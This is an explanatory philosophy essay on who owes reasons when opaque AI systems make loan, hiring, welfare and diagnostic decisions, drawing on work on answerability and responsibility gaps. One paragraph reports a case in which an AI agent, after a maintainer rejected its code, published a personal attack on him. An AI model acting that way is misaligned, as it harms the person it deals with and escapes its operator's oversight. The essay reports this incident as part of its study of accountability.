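# Answerability and opaque AI: who owes reasons when a decision cannot be explained

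## What it means to answer for a decision, and why opaque AI makes it hard

Answerability is a form of moral responsibility. People are answerable for what they did when others may properly ask them for their reasons. A doctor can be asked to explain a prescription, a judge a sentence, and a banker the decision to turn a customer away. Organisations now make many such decisions with the help of AI systems that learned their task from data. The people who use these systems often cannot explain how a given result was produced, and sometimes the engineers who built them cannot either. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether anyone still has to answer for these decisions, and about what that person could say.

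Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan. The loan officer enters her details into a program, which returns a score for the risk that she will not repay. The bank refuses everyone who scores above a certain cutoff, and she does, so the officer refuses her. When she asks why, he might reply, "The score was too high." If she presses him, he might add, "I trusted the model." If she asks what about her made the score high, he may only be able to say, "I don't know." Even if all three replies are honest, she may still not know why the bank refused her.

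### Three forms of responsibility

People who ask who was "responsible" for the refusal may mean different things. *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (Shoemaker, 2011) divides moral responsibility into the three forms in its title, and much later work on AI uses these terms. An act is attributable to someone when it shows something about his character or values, so that others can fairly call him generous or cruel for it. He is answerable for it when others may properly ask him for the reasons behind it, and accountable for it when they may properly blame, sanction or praise him.

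Smith (2012), a reply to Shoemaker also titled *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, disputes his whole division and returns to one of his examples. The mother of a serial killer judges her son to be worthless but cannot stop caring about him. Her care shows what sort of person she is, so it is attributable to her. But on Shoemaker's view she does not care for a reason, so it would be pointless to ask her to justify her care, and she is not answerable for it. We can extend his example so that some men come to the door for the son one night and she hides him. She did that for reasons, and anyone may ask what they were, so she is answerable for hiding him whether or not she is to blame. If she had good grounds to think the men were a lynch mob, her answer clears her, but if she knew they were the police and wanted him to get away, people may rightly blame her.

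We can ask someone for his reasons without accusing him. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on how people should supervise AI systems that act on their behalf, explains that someone who answers for an action avoids blame if he can justify or excuse it, and may be blamed if he can do neither. The loan applicant is still at the stage of asking. For all she knows, the refusal was correct, and she needs the reasons to find out whether she has anything to complain about.

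Smith defines answerability as being open "in principle" to demands for justification, because there may be nobody around with the standing to make them. The duty to give reasons is a separate obligation to reply when someone entitled to ask does so. An officer who shrugs and turns back to his screen when asked to explain a refusal is still answerable for it, but he has failed in his duty to give reasons.

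Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, complains that writers on technology usually consider only the person who acts and overlook the person affected, whom Coeckelbergh calls the "responsibility patient". She is entitled to ask for reasons, and others may ask on her behalf if she cannot.

### Reasons and causes

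Someone who asks "why?" may want a cause or a justification. In Smith's example, someone who asks a man why he is so short can at most want a cause, since nobody has to justify his height. The applicant in the bank wants a justification, and the officer's replies are unsatisfying partly because they switch between different kinds of answer.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* draws the usual distinctions. A justifying reason is a fact that counts in favour of an act, whether or not the person acting knew of it. A motivating reason is whatever that person took to count in favour of the act and acted upon. Other facts explain why the person acted but neither justify the act nor were what the person had in mind, and these belong with the act's causes. In Shakespeare's play, Othello kills Desdemona because Iago has persuaded him that she is unfaithful. Nothing justifies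 the killing. Othello's motivating reason is her supposed infidelity. His belief in it, which Iago caused, explains the killing.

"The score was too high" is a motivating reason, because the officer took the score to count against lending and acted on it. "I trusted the model" is a fact about the officer that explains why he went by the score, much as Othello's belief in Iago explains why he killed Desdemona, but it does not count against the applicant. The officer could strengthen his answer by adding that the model has a good record, for example that four in ten past borrowers with scores like hers failed to repay. That would show that he had grounds for relying on the model, but it would not tell her what in her file counted against her.

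The officer's third reply is "I don't know". Her score may have been high because her debts are already twice her yearly income, which is a good reason to refuse a loan, or because of the street she lives in, which is a bad reason. Either way, the officer would have seen the same number, refused her and given the same three replies, so nothing he can say tells her which reason applied.

Answering for a decision also means giving the reasons that actually led to it, even if other good reasons exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax is justified because it will reduce child obesity, but some ministers voted for it because they own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. Similarly, a bank could refuse an applicant, then search their file, find a large debt, and offer that as the reason even though the debt didn't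 lead to the refusal.

The case is harder when the model is usually right but is wrong about this applicant, who would have repaid the loan in full. Philosophers disagree about whether the officer had a justifying reason to refuse her. In an example of Bernard Williams's, a man orders a gin and tonic and is given a glass of petrol that looks the same. Objectivists hold that he has no reason to drink it, because what there is reason to do depends only on the facts. Perspectivists hold that he does have a reason, because his belief, though false, is reasonable. On the objectivist view, the most the officer can offer the applicant is the excuse that he acted sensibly on bad information. On the perspectivist view, he may have a full justification. Both views require him to be able to say why it was sensible to believe the score, which limits how much the disagreement matters to her.

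Reasons can also conflict. The applicant has a steady job and has never missed a payment, but she also took out a large debt last spring. The refusal is right only if the debt outweighs the rest. Talbert (2016), in a review of Shoemaker's later book *Responsibility from the Margins*, points out that on Shoemaker's account one may ask an answerable person both what counted in favor of his act and why he did it *instead of* not doing it. The loan officer would struggle to answer the second question because he did no weighing. The model combined everything in her file into a single number, and he compared that number with the cutoff. Even with a complete list of the facts that went into the model, he could not tell her why the debt counted for more than the job.

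### Why a learned model can be opaque

People rely every day on machines they do not understand, usually without minding. In *Deep opacity in AI*, Müller (2025) asks why AI should be different, and traces the worry to the human practice of justifying decisions. He gives the example of a credit card application that is rejected without explanation. He argues that someone who asks "why?" wants a justification in terms of reasons, and that a causal explanation alone is not enough.

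Müller supports this with two definitions from the philosophy of computer simulation. For Paul Humphreys, a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly everything that matters for knowing what the process yields and whether to believe it. In Juan Durán and Nico Formanek's revised wording, a process is opaque to someone who cannot access and survey all the steps of the *justification*. Both definitions make opacity relative to a person and a time, so a model can be opaque to the loan officer and clear to an engineer. But they differ on what would remove the opacity. If the bank gave the applicant a printout of every number inside the model, she would have all the causal detail but no justification. One true sentence about her debts might be all she wanted, even though it would leave out nearly all of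 that detail. Müller therefore asks for justification rather than full transparency. How much he asks for varies with the stakes, and he expects it from the people who use the system, not from the system itself.

The obstacle may simply be secrecy. The bank, or the firm that sold it the model, knows how the score is produced but does not disclose it. Müller calls this "shallow opacity". It is a matter of power, and the party with the power could end it at any time. *No One to Blame* (2026), a paper on why accountability for AI often fails, also counts proprietary and strategic secrecy as sources of opacity, alongside systems that are inherently unexplainable.

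A second obstacle is lack of expertise. The loan officer could have the full technical documentation and still not understand it. This problem is common in finance, and not only among front-desk staff. According to the technology news site DIGIT, the survey behind the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that, of the firms that used AI or planned to within three years, 46% said they had only a "partial understanding" of the AI technologies they used, while 34% claimed a complete one. The Bank attributed this to firms' growing use of models built by other companies. The firms were assessing themselves, so the share that really understands its models could well be lower.

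The third obstacle is the way many models are built. In older software, experts wrote the rules, such as refusing a loan if debts exceed half of income, and anyone with patience can trace a refusal back through them. The builders of a neural network, the most common kind of opaque model, write no rules for the decision. They collect records of past borrowers, including who repaid, and set up layers of simple calculating units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by "weights", combines the products and passes the result to the next layer. A training procedure then compares the network's output for a borrower with what that borrower did, adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error, and moves on to the next record, repeating this many thousands of times. The result is a long list of weights that together predict repayment well. Usually no single weight stands for "missed payments"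 or "unstable income", because each takes part in many calculations at once.

The builders can inspect every weight in the network. As Coeckelbergh says, they know how such a network works in general, but not how it arrives at a particular result for a particular person. Müller calls this "standard" or "black box" opacity, and stresses that it concerns what experts can find out as well as what they know today. Not every learned model is opaque. Anyone who can do arithmetic can follow a short formula that statisticians have fitted to past loans, with one weight for income and another for debts.

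These obstacles are easy to confuse, as a dispute over the Apple Card shows. In November 2019 the entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that the new card, issued by the bank Goldman Sachs, had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. He said a customer service agent could not explain the difference. His wife, Jamie Heinemeier Hansson (2019), wrote in *About the Apple Card* that the company's representatives told her "It's just the algorithm" and "It's just your credit score". These are almost exactly the loan officer's replies, and commentators took the dispute for a story about black boxes.

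The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found no unlawful discrimination in an analysis of nearly 400,000 applications from New York. When the regulator asked about the individuals who had complained to it, the bank could identify the factors behind each decision, such as income, indebtedness and missed payments, though a list of factors doesn't show how they were weighed against each other. The decisions were therefore opaque to the customers, and apparently to the agents on the telephone, but much less so to the bank. The explanations given to customers had stopped at the "algorithm", although the bank could have said more.

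The affair also shows that a remedy can come without an answer. Within days the bank raised Jamie Heinemeier Hansson's credit limit to match her husband's, but she complained, among other things, that the increase, too, came "without any real explanation".

Müller is mainly interested in "deep opacity", which concerns what a body of data might reveal under future methods or when combined with other data, rather than how opaque a particular model is. Suppose that the applicant gave the bank two years of her card payments and now asks whether they could show that she is ill. No expert can rule it out, however well he understands the bank's present model. That matters a great deal for privacy and consent, but less for the question of why she was refused, which is about one decision that the bank has already made with one particular model.

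### What a responsibility gap is

Now suppose the obstacle is the stubborn kind, and nobody at the bank or the firm that built the model can say why the applicant's score was high. Many philosophers call this a responsibility gap. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva 2024), an overview of the debate, defines a gap as a mismatch between the amount of responsibility that, according to robust intuitions, someone should bear and the amount that the leading theories of responsibility allow anyone to assign. A gap can therefore exist even when some people are partly responsible. When a ferry sank in the English Channel in 1987 and nearly two hundred people drowned, the official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, yet the courts could identify no individual seriously enough at fault. Many people had done something wrong, but their faults did not seem to add up to the size of the disaster.

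A hurricane that flattens a house creates no responsibility gap if people took all reasonable precautions, because nobody thinks on reflection that someone *ought* to bear responsibility for the wind. The owner may still, understandably, want somebody to blame. If the city had let its flood walls crumble, there would be officials to ask. Da Silva also reports a stricter test from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, under which a gap exists only if something that is at least minimally an agent does a thing for which nobody is responsible, but for which a human who did it would have been responsible. A storm is not even a minimal agent, and it is far from obvious whether a program that scores loan applications is one. A reader who thinks the program is a mere calculator will find no gap in the loan case on Himmelreich's test, however opaque the program may be.

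Da Silva's broader definition depends too heavily on the word "robust". The owner of the house also has strong feelings, but they do not count. The applicant's case is different because people chose to make this decision and to use this model, and could have done otherwise. That is a good reason to take her demand seriously, and also a reason to suspect that somebody can be asked for reasons after all.

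Much of the writing on gaps is about having nobody to blame. Da Silva argues that there can also be a gap when there is nobody to give an explanation, and that either kind can exist without the other. There is an answerability gap only if the officer's ignorance, together with everyone else's, means that the applicant has nobody she may properly ask. If she may properly ask the officer and he has nothing to tell her, he is failing in a duty and there is no gap. Müller comes close to treating ignorance as enough for a gap when he writes that he cannot be responsible for what he cannot know. That seems hasty. Müller himself points out that criminal law considers what a person should have known, and the officer knows at least that he is turning people away because of a number he cannot explain.

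The case raises three questions. The first is whether anyone is answerable for the refusal, such as the officer, the managers who set the cutoff or the firm that built the model. The second is what an answerable person owes the applicant if he cannot explain the refusal. He might owe her an honest admission, a fresh look at her file, an apology or money, and some philosophers think a person should step forward to offer such things even if he was never fully responsible. The third is what has to be explainable before anyone can answer her at all. It might be how the model got from her file to the score, or it might be enough for the bank to explain why it relies on such scores. People throughout the bank can answer for the refusal if they only have to defend relying on the model, but everyone may be unable to if they have to explain the score itself.

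## The case that opaque AI leaves people without answers they are owed

Several philosophers think that the loan applicant has a grievance even if the bank was right to refuse her. Their view comes down to a short argument:

1. Decision makers owe reasons to the people whom their decisions affect.
2. Someone who relies on an opaque system cannot give those reasons.
3. So people who face such decisions go without something that a decision maker owes them.

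The argument works only if "reasons" means the same thing in both premises. The loan officer can give the bank's reasons for relying on the model but not the reasons for the applicant's score, so the argument depends on which he owes her. The philosophers who defend a duty to give reasons disagree about what would fulfil it and who may ask for reasons.

### Who may ask for reasons

Coeckelbergh begins with two conditions for responsibility that go back to Aristotle. A person must control what he does, and he must know what he is doing. Aristotle noted that a person can be ignorant of the instrument he is using, among other things, but modern philosophers often leave the instrument out. A banker who cannot explain why an AI system recommends refusing credit does not know his instrument well enough, so in one sense he does not know what he is doing. That is one reason to want systems that people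 can explain. Coeckelbergh thinks the banker also fails the applicant, because someone whose actions affect other people must be able to answer when they ask why.

The banker can know what he is doing and still be guilty of leaving the applicant without an answer. This would happen if an engineer explained the model to him in confidence and the bank forbade him to pass any of it on.

Coeckelbergh's argument allows a great many people to ask for reasons. After an air crash, they include the surviving passengers and crew and the families of the dead. They also include people harmed by a system when nobody made a decision about them, such as a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car. But being affected cannot be enough to entitle someone to reasons. When a bank refuses a woman a mortgage, the owner of the house she hoped to buy loses a sale, but the loan officer surely does not owe him an account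 of her debts.

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) defends a narrower group's claim to an explanation. In 2009, as part of an effort to improve its schools, Washington, D.C., introduced a complex and secret scoring model called IMPACT to identify low-performing teachers. Teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how anyone could defend judging people by a measure they could not explain.

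Vredenburgh uses the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account of rights, in which a right limits what decision makers may do at their own discretion. To establish a right, one has to show that it protects an important interest that many people share, that nothing else would protect the interest as well, and that the burden it imposes is tolerable. The interest here is "informed self-advocacy", a person's ability to look after herself inside an institution that has power over her. She needs to be able to influence its rules, plan around them, and get mistakes corrected.

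The loan applicant can do none of this well. If she knew that the bank gives most weight to debt, she could pay hers down before applying again. If she knew that the bank still listed a debt she had paid off, she could appeal. And if she knew that the bank counts her street against her, she and her neighbours could campaign against the rule.

Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to answer the objection that people may only need evidence that something has gone wrong, which is often easier to provide than an explanation. Behm applied for a number of low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and complained to the federal agency that handles such cases. Most people have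 no lawyer in the family and would have learned very little from the word "red". They would have needed to know what the employers thought the test measured and why it mattered for the job. That seems right about applicants who act alone, though an auditor with good statistics might catch the same discrimination without explaining anything to them.

The right belongs to people inside hierarchical institutions they cannot reasonably avoid, either because the institution can coerce them or because it distributes goods they need for a decent life, such as jobs and credit. The applicant therefore has a claim, but the owner of the house does not. The pedestrian's case is harder to fit under this right, because the car's maker never had the kind of standing authority over her that an employer has over its staff.

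Vredenburgh asks fairly little of decision makers. They must state the relevant rule and the main reasons in its favour, and tell people what they generally have to do to satisfy it. They need not reconstruct the calculation behind one decision, or say what was in the mind of the person who made it. Many people would struggle to use even this information, so they should also get free expert help, as welfare claimants in some places do from caseworkers. Some processes are so complex that any statement of their rules would be rough and partly wrong. If such a process imposes serious harms or decides what people are entitled to, the institution may not use it unless people have an opportunity to understand how to comply. If it hands out benefits, rougher explanations may be enough.

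Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, starts from power rather than what the individual needs. Governments use AI to allocate welfare and help decide who stays in jail before trial, and social media companies use it to decide which posts people see. In doing so they often govern, which for Lazar means settling, implementing and enforcing the norms by which an institution works. Those who govern must follow proper procedures, and the community must have authorised them. Lazar argues that both requirements depend on people being able to check that they are met.

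Lazar imagines a town that picks a thousand litter constables at random, using a secret computer system that keeps no record of its choices. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up litter you did not drop. He cannot prove that he is a constable, and you have no way to check. Lazar concludes that the town has tried to give the constable authority over you and failed.

If so, a government that relies on opaque systems has a problem even when its decisions are good. Lazar gives the example of a person who makes every choice by horoscope and happens to prosper. That person is less in charge of their life than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. Similarly, a community governs itself less when its officials follow a model that nobody understands.

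Lazar thinks the powerful owe explanations to the people whose freedom they restrict, but above all to the whole political community. Any reasonably competent citizen should be able to find out whether the community's decisions are legitimate. Officials may often explain the system instead of each case. They would have to disclose, among other things, which rule the system applies, which data its builders used, and whether a trivial change to someone's file would reverse the result.

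The loan applicant gets little from this. Lazar distinguishes companies that govern on the public's behalf, as platforms do when they enforce copyright law, from companies that only do business with the public's permission. An ordinary bank seems to be the second kind. It must be able to show that it has permission to operate, but Lazar allows that the demand for proper procedure may not apply to it. A state housing agency that used the same model to allocate homes would owe citizens the full account.

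Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, takes up Lazar's duty but defines legitimacy differently, as a widespread belief that those in power use their power rightfully. Opacity is a defect on this view because people who cannot see the reasons for decisions will find even accurate ones arbitrary. Where nobody can explain each decision, Abiri accepts substitutes: published principles for the whole system, short letters in plain language, and a reliable way to get a second look. The applicant might well prefer a second look to an explanation. But if legitimacy depends only on what people believe, a bank could secure it with a plausible letter of invented reasons. Lazar rules this out by requiring a *justified* understanding, and points out that followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory also feel that they understand politics.

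### Why there may be no reasons to give

Neither Vredenburgh nor Lazar asks the bank to trace one applicant's score through a neural network. Their arguments show that opacity deprives people of answers only if opacity stops institutions from describing their rules, not just their calculations.

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that sent automated debt notices to people on benefits. The software took each person's yearly income and assumed they had earned it evenly through the year. Many claimants had seasonal or irregular work, so they received demands for money they did not owe. Vredenburgh reports that publicity about the general method allowed people to correct mistakes without learning exactly how the software had handled their own files.

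The loan model is a harder case because it may contain no simple rule to publicise. Engineers can build a simpler model whose outputs mostly match, and state its rules instead. Vredenburgh accepts approximations of this kind. They may help an applicant plan her next application, but they are less useful for contesting the last one, since the two models may differ in her case.

Andreas Matthias brought the term "responsibility gap" into the debate about learning machines in 2004. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) summarises his argument that people are responsible only for what they can know about and control, and that a machine that keeps learning from its surroundings is very hard to predict or control. He concludes that society must either do without such machines or accept that sometimes no human being will be responsible for what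 they do.

Matthias was mainly concerned with blame, and his argument depends on machines being unpredictable. People usually ask for reasons afterwards, though. A driver may be unable to predict that her tyre will burst, but a mechanic can look at it the next day and tell her why it did. Unpredictable machines leave people without answers only if they are also hard to explain once the damage is done.

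Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore divide the problem into four gaps, two of which concern explanation. In the "moral accountability gap", people become less able to explain their conduct to one another. Their example is a doctor who uses an AI system to make a diagnosis and cannot tell the patient what the diagnosis is based on. In the "public accountability gap", citizens cannot get explanations from public agencies. Despite their names, both gaps concern answerability, because what is missing is an explanation rather than someone to blame. The other two gaps are a shortage of people to blame and a failure by those who build and use AI to recognise or meet their obligations.

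They also say why this matters when nobody has done anything wrong. Friends ask each other why they turned down a job or took up the guitar, usually without any thought of blame. Being able to reply is part of being a reflective person among others. People who expect questions also tend to think harder about what they are doing.

Public agencies can lose the ability to explain their decisions even without using a neural network. A caseworker once met the claimant and had some freedom to decide. When an agency automates the work, much of that freedom passes to programmers and data analysts, who never meet the claimant and may work for an outside company. Agencies also share records, so an error may have several sources. As in the Apple Card dispute, somebody may well know the reasons even though the official handling the claim does not.

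*No One to Blame*, a 2026 study by Long Hoang Nguyen and three colleagues at universities in Munich and Kassel, provides some evidence of how people who work with AI see these obstacles. The team analysed 15 academic papers and 27 interviews that they had already conducted for a wider project on AI accountability. Thirteen interviewees had technical jobs, seven worked in law, and seven had what the researchers call a sociotechnical perspective, for example through research on responsible AI. The researchers recruited them through LinkedIn and personal contacts. One researcher coded all the transcripts, and the team settled disagreements at regular meetings.

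Nguyen and colleagues define accountability as an obligation to explain and justify one's conduct and to face the consequences, so it includes answerability. They list 20 conditions, including opacity, that they believe make accountability impossible, however hard people try, unless someone changes the arrangement of people, systems and institutions. An engineer told them that it is hard to blame anyone when a probabilistic system goes wrong.

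However, the interviewees said more about other obstacles. The researchers marked 16 interview passages on opacity, 38 on unclear or conflicting regulation, and 24 on responsibility scattered across several companies. In the academic papers, opacity had the most passages, with 54. The researchers warn that these counts do not measure how common each obstacle is, and the interviewers' questions will have influenced them. The counts are still a reason to doubt that opacity is the main obstacle to getting answers. The interviews also show only what 27 professionals think, and cannot show that nobody could have answered in a particular case.

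The study also examines a real incident in which an AI agent running on the open-source program OpenClaw submitted code to a popular software library. When one of the library's maintainers rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him. Neither the operator nor onlookers could work out why, and for over a week nobody could identify the operator. The maintainer had nobody to ask for an explanation, and the operator might have been able to tell him little. Better records of who runs which agent would have identified the operator but would not have explained the attack.

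### Herbert, April and the human decision maker

Some philosophers believe that the right kind of explanation can close responsibility gaps, as long as a person makes the final decision. In their example, Herbert, a human resources manager, has to fill an important post. April, a Black woman, applies, and the company's AI system recommends against her because of her race and gender. Herbert reasonably believes that the system has no such bias, because a trustworthy body has accredited it.

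These philosophers are mainly concerned with blame, and they give two reasons why there should be someone April can rightly blame. Herbert will take more care if he may be blamed for a bad decision. And if nobody is to blame, April is in the same position as the victim of a natural disaster, which seems wrong given how many people were involved in setting up and using the system. They grant that it would help April somewhat if someone merely answered for the decision, by giving his reasons and admitting they were bad. They treat this as the lesser demand because they think she should also be able to resent someone and call for sanctions.

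If the company lets the system reject candidates by itself, nobody decided to reject April, and she can at most blame the people who built, bought or approved the system. They will often have an excuse. Each made a small contribution, and even a well-tested system can go wrong when the facts combine in an unusual way. It may even be the least biased system anyone could have built. The philosophers conclude that in most high-stakes cases a person, here Herbert, should make the decision and treat the system's output as advice. They make an exception for cases such as self-driving cars, where a person may not have time to step in.

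Being in charge is not enough to make Herbert blameworthy, because people are directly to blame only for what they are in a position to know they are doing. Suppose someone flips a light switch and, because of a freak fault, electrocutes her neighbour. She knows she is turning on a light but has no way of knowing she is electrocuting anyone, so she is not directly to blame for electrocuting him. Likewise, Herbert knows he is rejecting April but is in no position to know he is discriminating against her.

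An explanation could put him in that position. If he sees that April's race and gender counted against her, he knows what he would be doing by following the recommendation. Usually the explanation would be less direct, and might mention her university, hobbies and postcode. Herbert might recognise a historically Black university and a mainly Black neighbourhood, become suspicious, and check how the system rates candidates who are otherwise like her. It would then be harder for him to plead ignorance.

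Explanations matter most when Herbert and the system disagree. In a fuller version of the case, he reads the ten best applications himself and puts April in his top three because of her grades, work experience, time abroad and knowledge of a foreign language, but the system leaves her out of its top three. Herbert's reasons are good, but he could be wrong. The system may be biased, or it may have detected a pattern he missed, for instance that people with April's combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Without an explanation, he cannot compare the system's reasons with his own, so the philosophers conclude that his decision will be arbitrary whatever he decides.

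They argue that an opaque system is either useless to Herbert or undermines the responsibility that the company wanted him to bear. When the system agrees with him, he would have made the same decision without it. When it disagrees and he is open to persuasion, he cannot responsibly decide whether to follow it.

This goes too far. Herbert can be more confident in a judgement when a reliable and independent source shares it, and when he and the system disagree, its record may be good enough to justify deferring to it. But if he defers, then like the loan officer he could not tell April why she in particular lost out, and he still could not rule out that he was discriminating against her. The dilemma is therefore a stronger argument about what Herbert can answer for than about whether he can make good decisions.

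The philosophers recommend explanations that state which pieces of information counted for or against April in the system's recommendation, and how heavily. They call these the system's motivating reasons. A piece of information qualifies if it plays the right part in determining the output, and the system need not be aware of it. With such an explanation, Herbert can find out whether he has a fact wrong, such as how long April has worked in the field, or whether he and the system weigh the same facts differently.

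They illustrate this with a version of the case where April got into Yale after her mother bribed the university. In the system's recommendation, the bribe cancels the value of the degree and also counts against April's integrity. Herbert, who has few scruples here, agrees that the degree is now worth little, but he thinks April's rich and well-connected family would make her an asset. If he had learned only that the system would have recommended her had there been no bribe, he could not have told whether the bribe cancelled the degree's value, counted against her integrity, or did both. He needs to know this to see where he disagrees with the system.

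### Whether explainable AI can restore responsibility

Such reasons are hard to get out of a neural network. A common approach is to build a simpler model that gives similar outputs for people who resemble April, and to read the reasons off that. Critics doubt that existing techniques are good enough to close the gap. Suppose the simpler model points to April's frequent changes of job, when her postcode actually caused the network's unfavourable output. Herbert checks her employment history, finds that she has changed jobs often, and rejects her. He is still discriminating against her, but now he has a better excuse, because he asked for an explanation and checked it. An unfaithful explanation could therefore widen the gap. How often real methods mislead people in this way is an empirical question.

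Other problems would remain even if every explanation were faithful. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against "technical solutionism", the hope that better AI techniques will fix the problem of responsibility without changing how people and institutions behave. Herbert may have forty files to finish before lunch, or a manager who expects him to follow the ranking. April may also never see the explanation, because in Coeckelbergh's argument it goes to Herbert, so that he can know what he is doing. He or someone else at the company would have to pass it on.

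The remedy's defenders have a good reply to part of this. They claim only that explanations make it easier for Herbert to know what he is doing, not that they guarantee it. People also greatly simplify when they explain their own actions, and their explanations are still useful. If an incomplete explanation makes Herbert suspicious, he can compare April with similar candidates, and that comparison does not depend on the simple model being right.

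However, Herbert will make the comparison only if something prompts him to, and a misleading explanation would lead him to the wrong part of April's file. The company could solve this by requiring the comparison in every close case, regardless of the explanation. Detecting bias would then depend largely on the checking rather than on the explanation. If April asked, Herbert could also tell her what he looked at, whom he compared her with and why he followed the recommendation, even if he missed the bias and is not to blame for it.

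## The case for asking someone to fill the gap, and when

Suppose Herbert, his company and the engineers all took reasonable care, and the system still counted April's race against her. Perhaps nobody is then fully responsible for her rejection, but she could still want someone to explain it, apologise for it or make up for it. Da Silva (2024), in *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps*, asks when people in her position may rightly call on somebody to do so.

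### What filling a gap involves

In a case that Da Silva takes from Matthias and calls False Positives, programmers build an AI tool that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no specialist doctors. A missed cancer can kill, so they do everything possible to avoid missing one, but they take much less care to avoid false alarms. The tool meets the legal standards for safety and efficacy, but it tells a significant number of healthy people that they have cancer, which causes them serious financial, practical and emotional problems. Under the standard theories of responsibility, nobody is fully responsible for all of this harm.

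Da Silva removes the company behind the tool from the case, because many readers will reply that the company is responsible. In the revised case, various people each worked on part of the project in a garage. Even taken together, they do not meet the conditions for being responsible for the whole harm, and they are too loosely organised for the group itself to count as an agent.

Someone fills a gap when he does what a fully responsible person would have owed, although he was not fully responsible himself. Da Silva thinks that holding people responsible serves certain functions, including blame, compensation and apology. If the false alarms leave patients with medical bills that nobody is obliged to cover, whoever pays them fills that gap. He takes on only what is missing, so a programmer who already owes the patients an apology for careless testing still owes it after someone else has paid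 the bills.

A person can also agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever happens. Filling a gap is different, because it comes after the harm and responds to what the victims then lack. It also differs from fining people to make them more careful next time.

### Why some gaps should stay open

Da Silva disputes the idea that somebody should fill every gap. He borrows the philosopher Christian List's point that we cannot show someone is responsible just by pointing out that there would otherwise be a gap. He also distrusts the feeling that someone must be blamed. Research suggests that people want to see somebody take the blame for large-scale harm, and they may want this whether or not anyone deserves it. Whoever fills the gap also bears a burden that the best theories of responsibility would have spared them.

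Da Silva uses a case called Beneficial Health Good to argue against people who would rather prevent gaps by keeping the technology off the market. In this case, another AI tool detects lung cancer early, works without a doctor and greatly improves patients' life expectancy. It also saves the health system time and money for other care. It still raises false alarms, but far fewer. Banning it to avoid a gap would leave many people ill. Da Silva leaves open whether anyone has to fill the gap in this case, and suggests that a no-fault scheme, which pays injured people without establishing who was to blame, could provide many of the same benefits as filling it.

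### The six conditions

Da Silva proposes that someone should fill a gap when six conditions hold:

1. The situation threatens more than trivial harm.
2. Nobody could avoid the gap, or there are good reasons to let it arise.
3. Somebody is able to address the harm.
4. Addressing it would secure a responsibility-relevant good, which is something that people want from holding others responsible, such as an apology or compensation.
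5. There are reasons to call on a particular person or organisation.
6. No other acceptable means would secure the same good.

Da Silva illustrates trivial harm with an AI tool that sets prices for film rentals. It rarely errs, but when it does, customers pay up to a dollar too much. A refund system would cost far more than a dollar per customer. If a million people overpay, the total could reach a million dollars, and Da Silva admits that he cannot say exactly where triviality ends. Less harm is probably needed to warrant an explanation than a refund, since the company could publish a single explanation for all million customers.

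False Positives satisfies the second condition because the places that use the tool have no specialists, and patients there would otherwise get no accurate diagnosis. The bank in the loan case might not satisfy it. If a short formula that anyone could follow predicted repayment almost as well as its neural network, the bank had little reason to let the gap arise. This does not excuse the bank. Da Silva argues that once a gap exists, it has in a sense become unavoidable, and others may still call on someone to fill it. That seems right, but it means that this condition matters a great deal when the bank is choosing a model and hardly at all afterwards.

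Whether somebody can address the harm depends on what the victims need. A company has the money to compensate people who had a false alarm, but the programmers in the garage may not. A company cannot suffer punishment as a person does, which is partly why the law sometimes holds its officers liable instead.

Somebody who could fill a gap may still be the wrong person to ask. In Scapegoat 1, a ship sinks, and full responsibility falls on a poorly paid middle manager. His post is mostly symbolic and has few real duties, but its description is so complicated that people can read it as making him responsible for every crash. In Scapegoat 2, separate teams each build one component of a cancer-detection tool. The tool passes its safety tests, then adapts to new data in a way that causes many misdiagnoses. To get a licence, the developers had to name someone responsible for errors. They held a lottery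 to decide which team would choose, and the winning team voted for its least popular member, who had mostly helped the others. That person now faces moral condemnation and legal liability.

These arrangements are unfair, and they would be useless to a patient who wanted an answer, because an unpopular assistant can hand over his savings but can say very little about how a tool that other people built went wrong.

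The philosophers Johannes Himmelreich and Holly Lawford-Smith do not share Da Silva's worry about scapegoats. They imagine a large corporation that has contaminated a water supply and asks an after-hours cleaner, who had nothing to do with the contamination, to resign and make a large charitable donation on its behalf. They think the cleaner may freely agree in return for a generous payment. Da Silva disagrees and adds that even a willing cleaner could not provide the good of an apology.

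### How an answer differs from punishment and payment

Filling a gap always burdens someone, and Da Silva thinks only a responsibility-relevant good can justify that burden. Suppose a court punished one of the programmers in False Positives, and other programmers became more careful as a result. That benefit would not count, because the patients would still lack whatever they were missing. The satisfaction of seeing someone suffer does not count either. Beyond this, he does not try to settle what responsibility is for, but he asks anyone who wants a gap closed to name the good at stake and explain how their proposal would secure it.

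Providing answers is not among the three functions he starts with. According to *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the wider debate about AI similarly concentrates on who did something and is liable for it, and only to some extent on people's obligation to justify what they did with good reasons.

Da Silva does treat answerability as a separate good, however, and it works differently from the others. Someone can fill a gap in answerability without facing a direct sanction. A doctor can explain a false diagnosis without losing her licence or paying a fine, whereas a gap in punishment remains until somebody is punished. Payment hurts less than punishment, but it still takes money from someone. An insurer can pay a patient's bills without knowing anything about neural networks, but nobody can give the patient an answer unless the circumstances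 are explainable. Da Silva offers this as the reason some people believe that opaque AI creates gaps. He does not specify whether what must be explainable is how the tool reached its result or people's grounds for relying on it.

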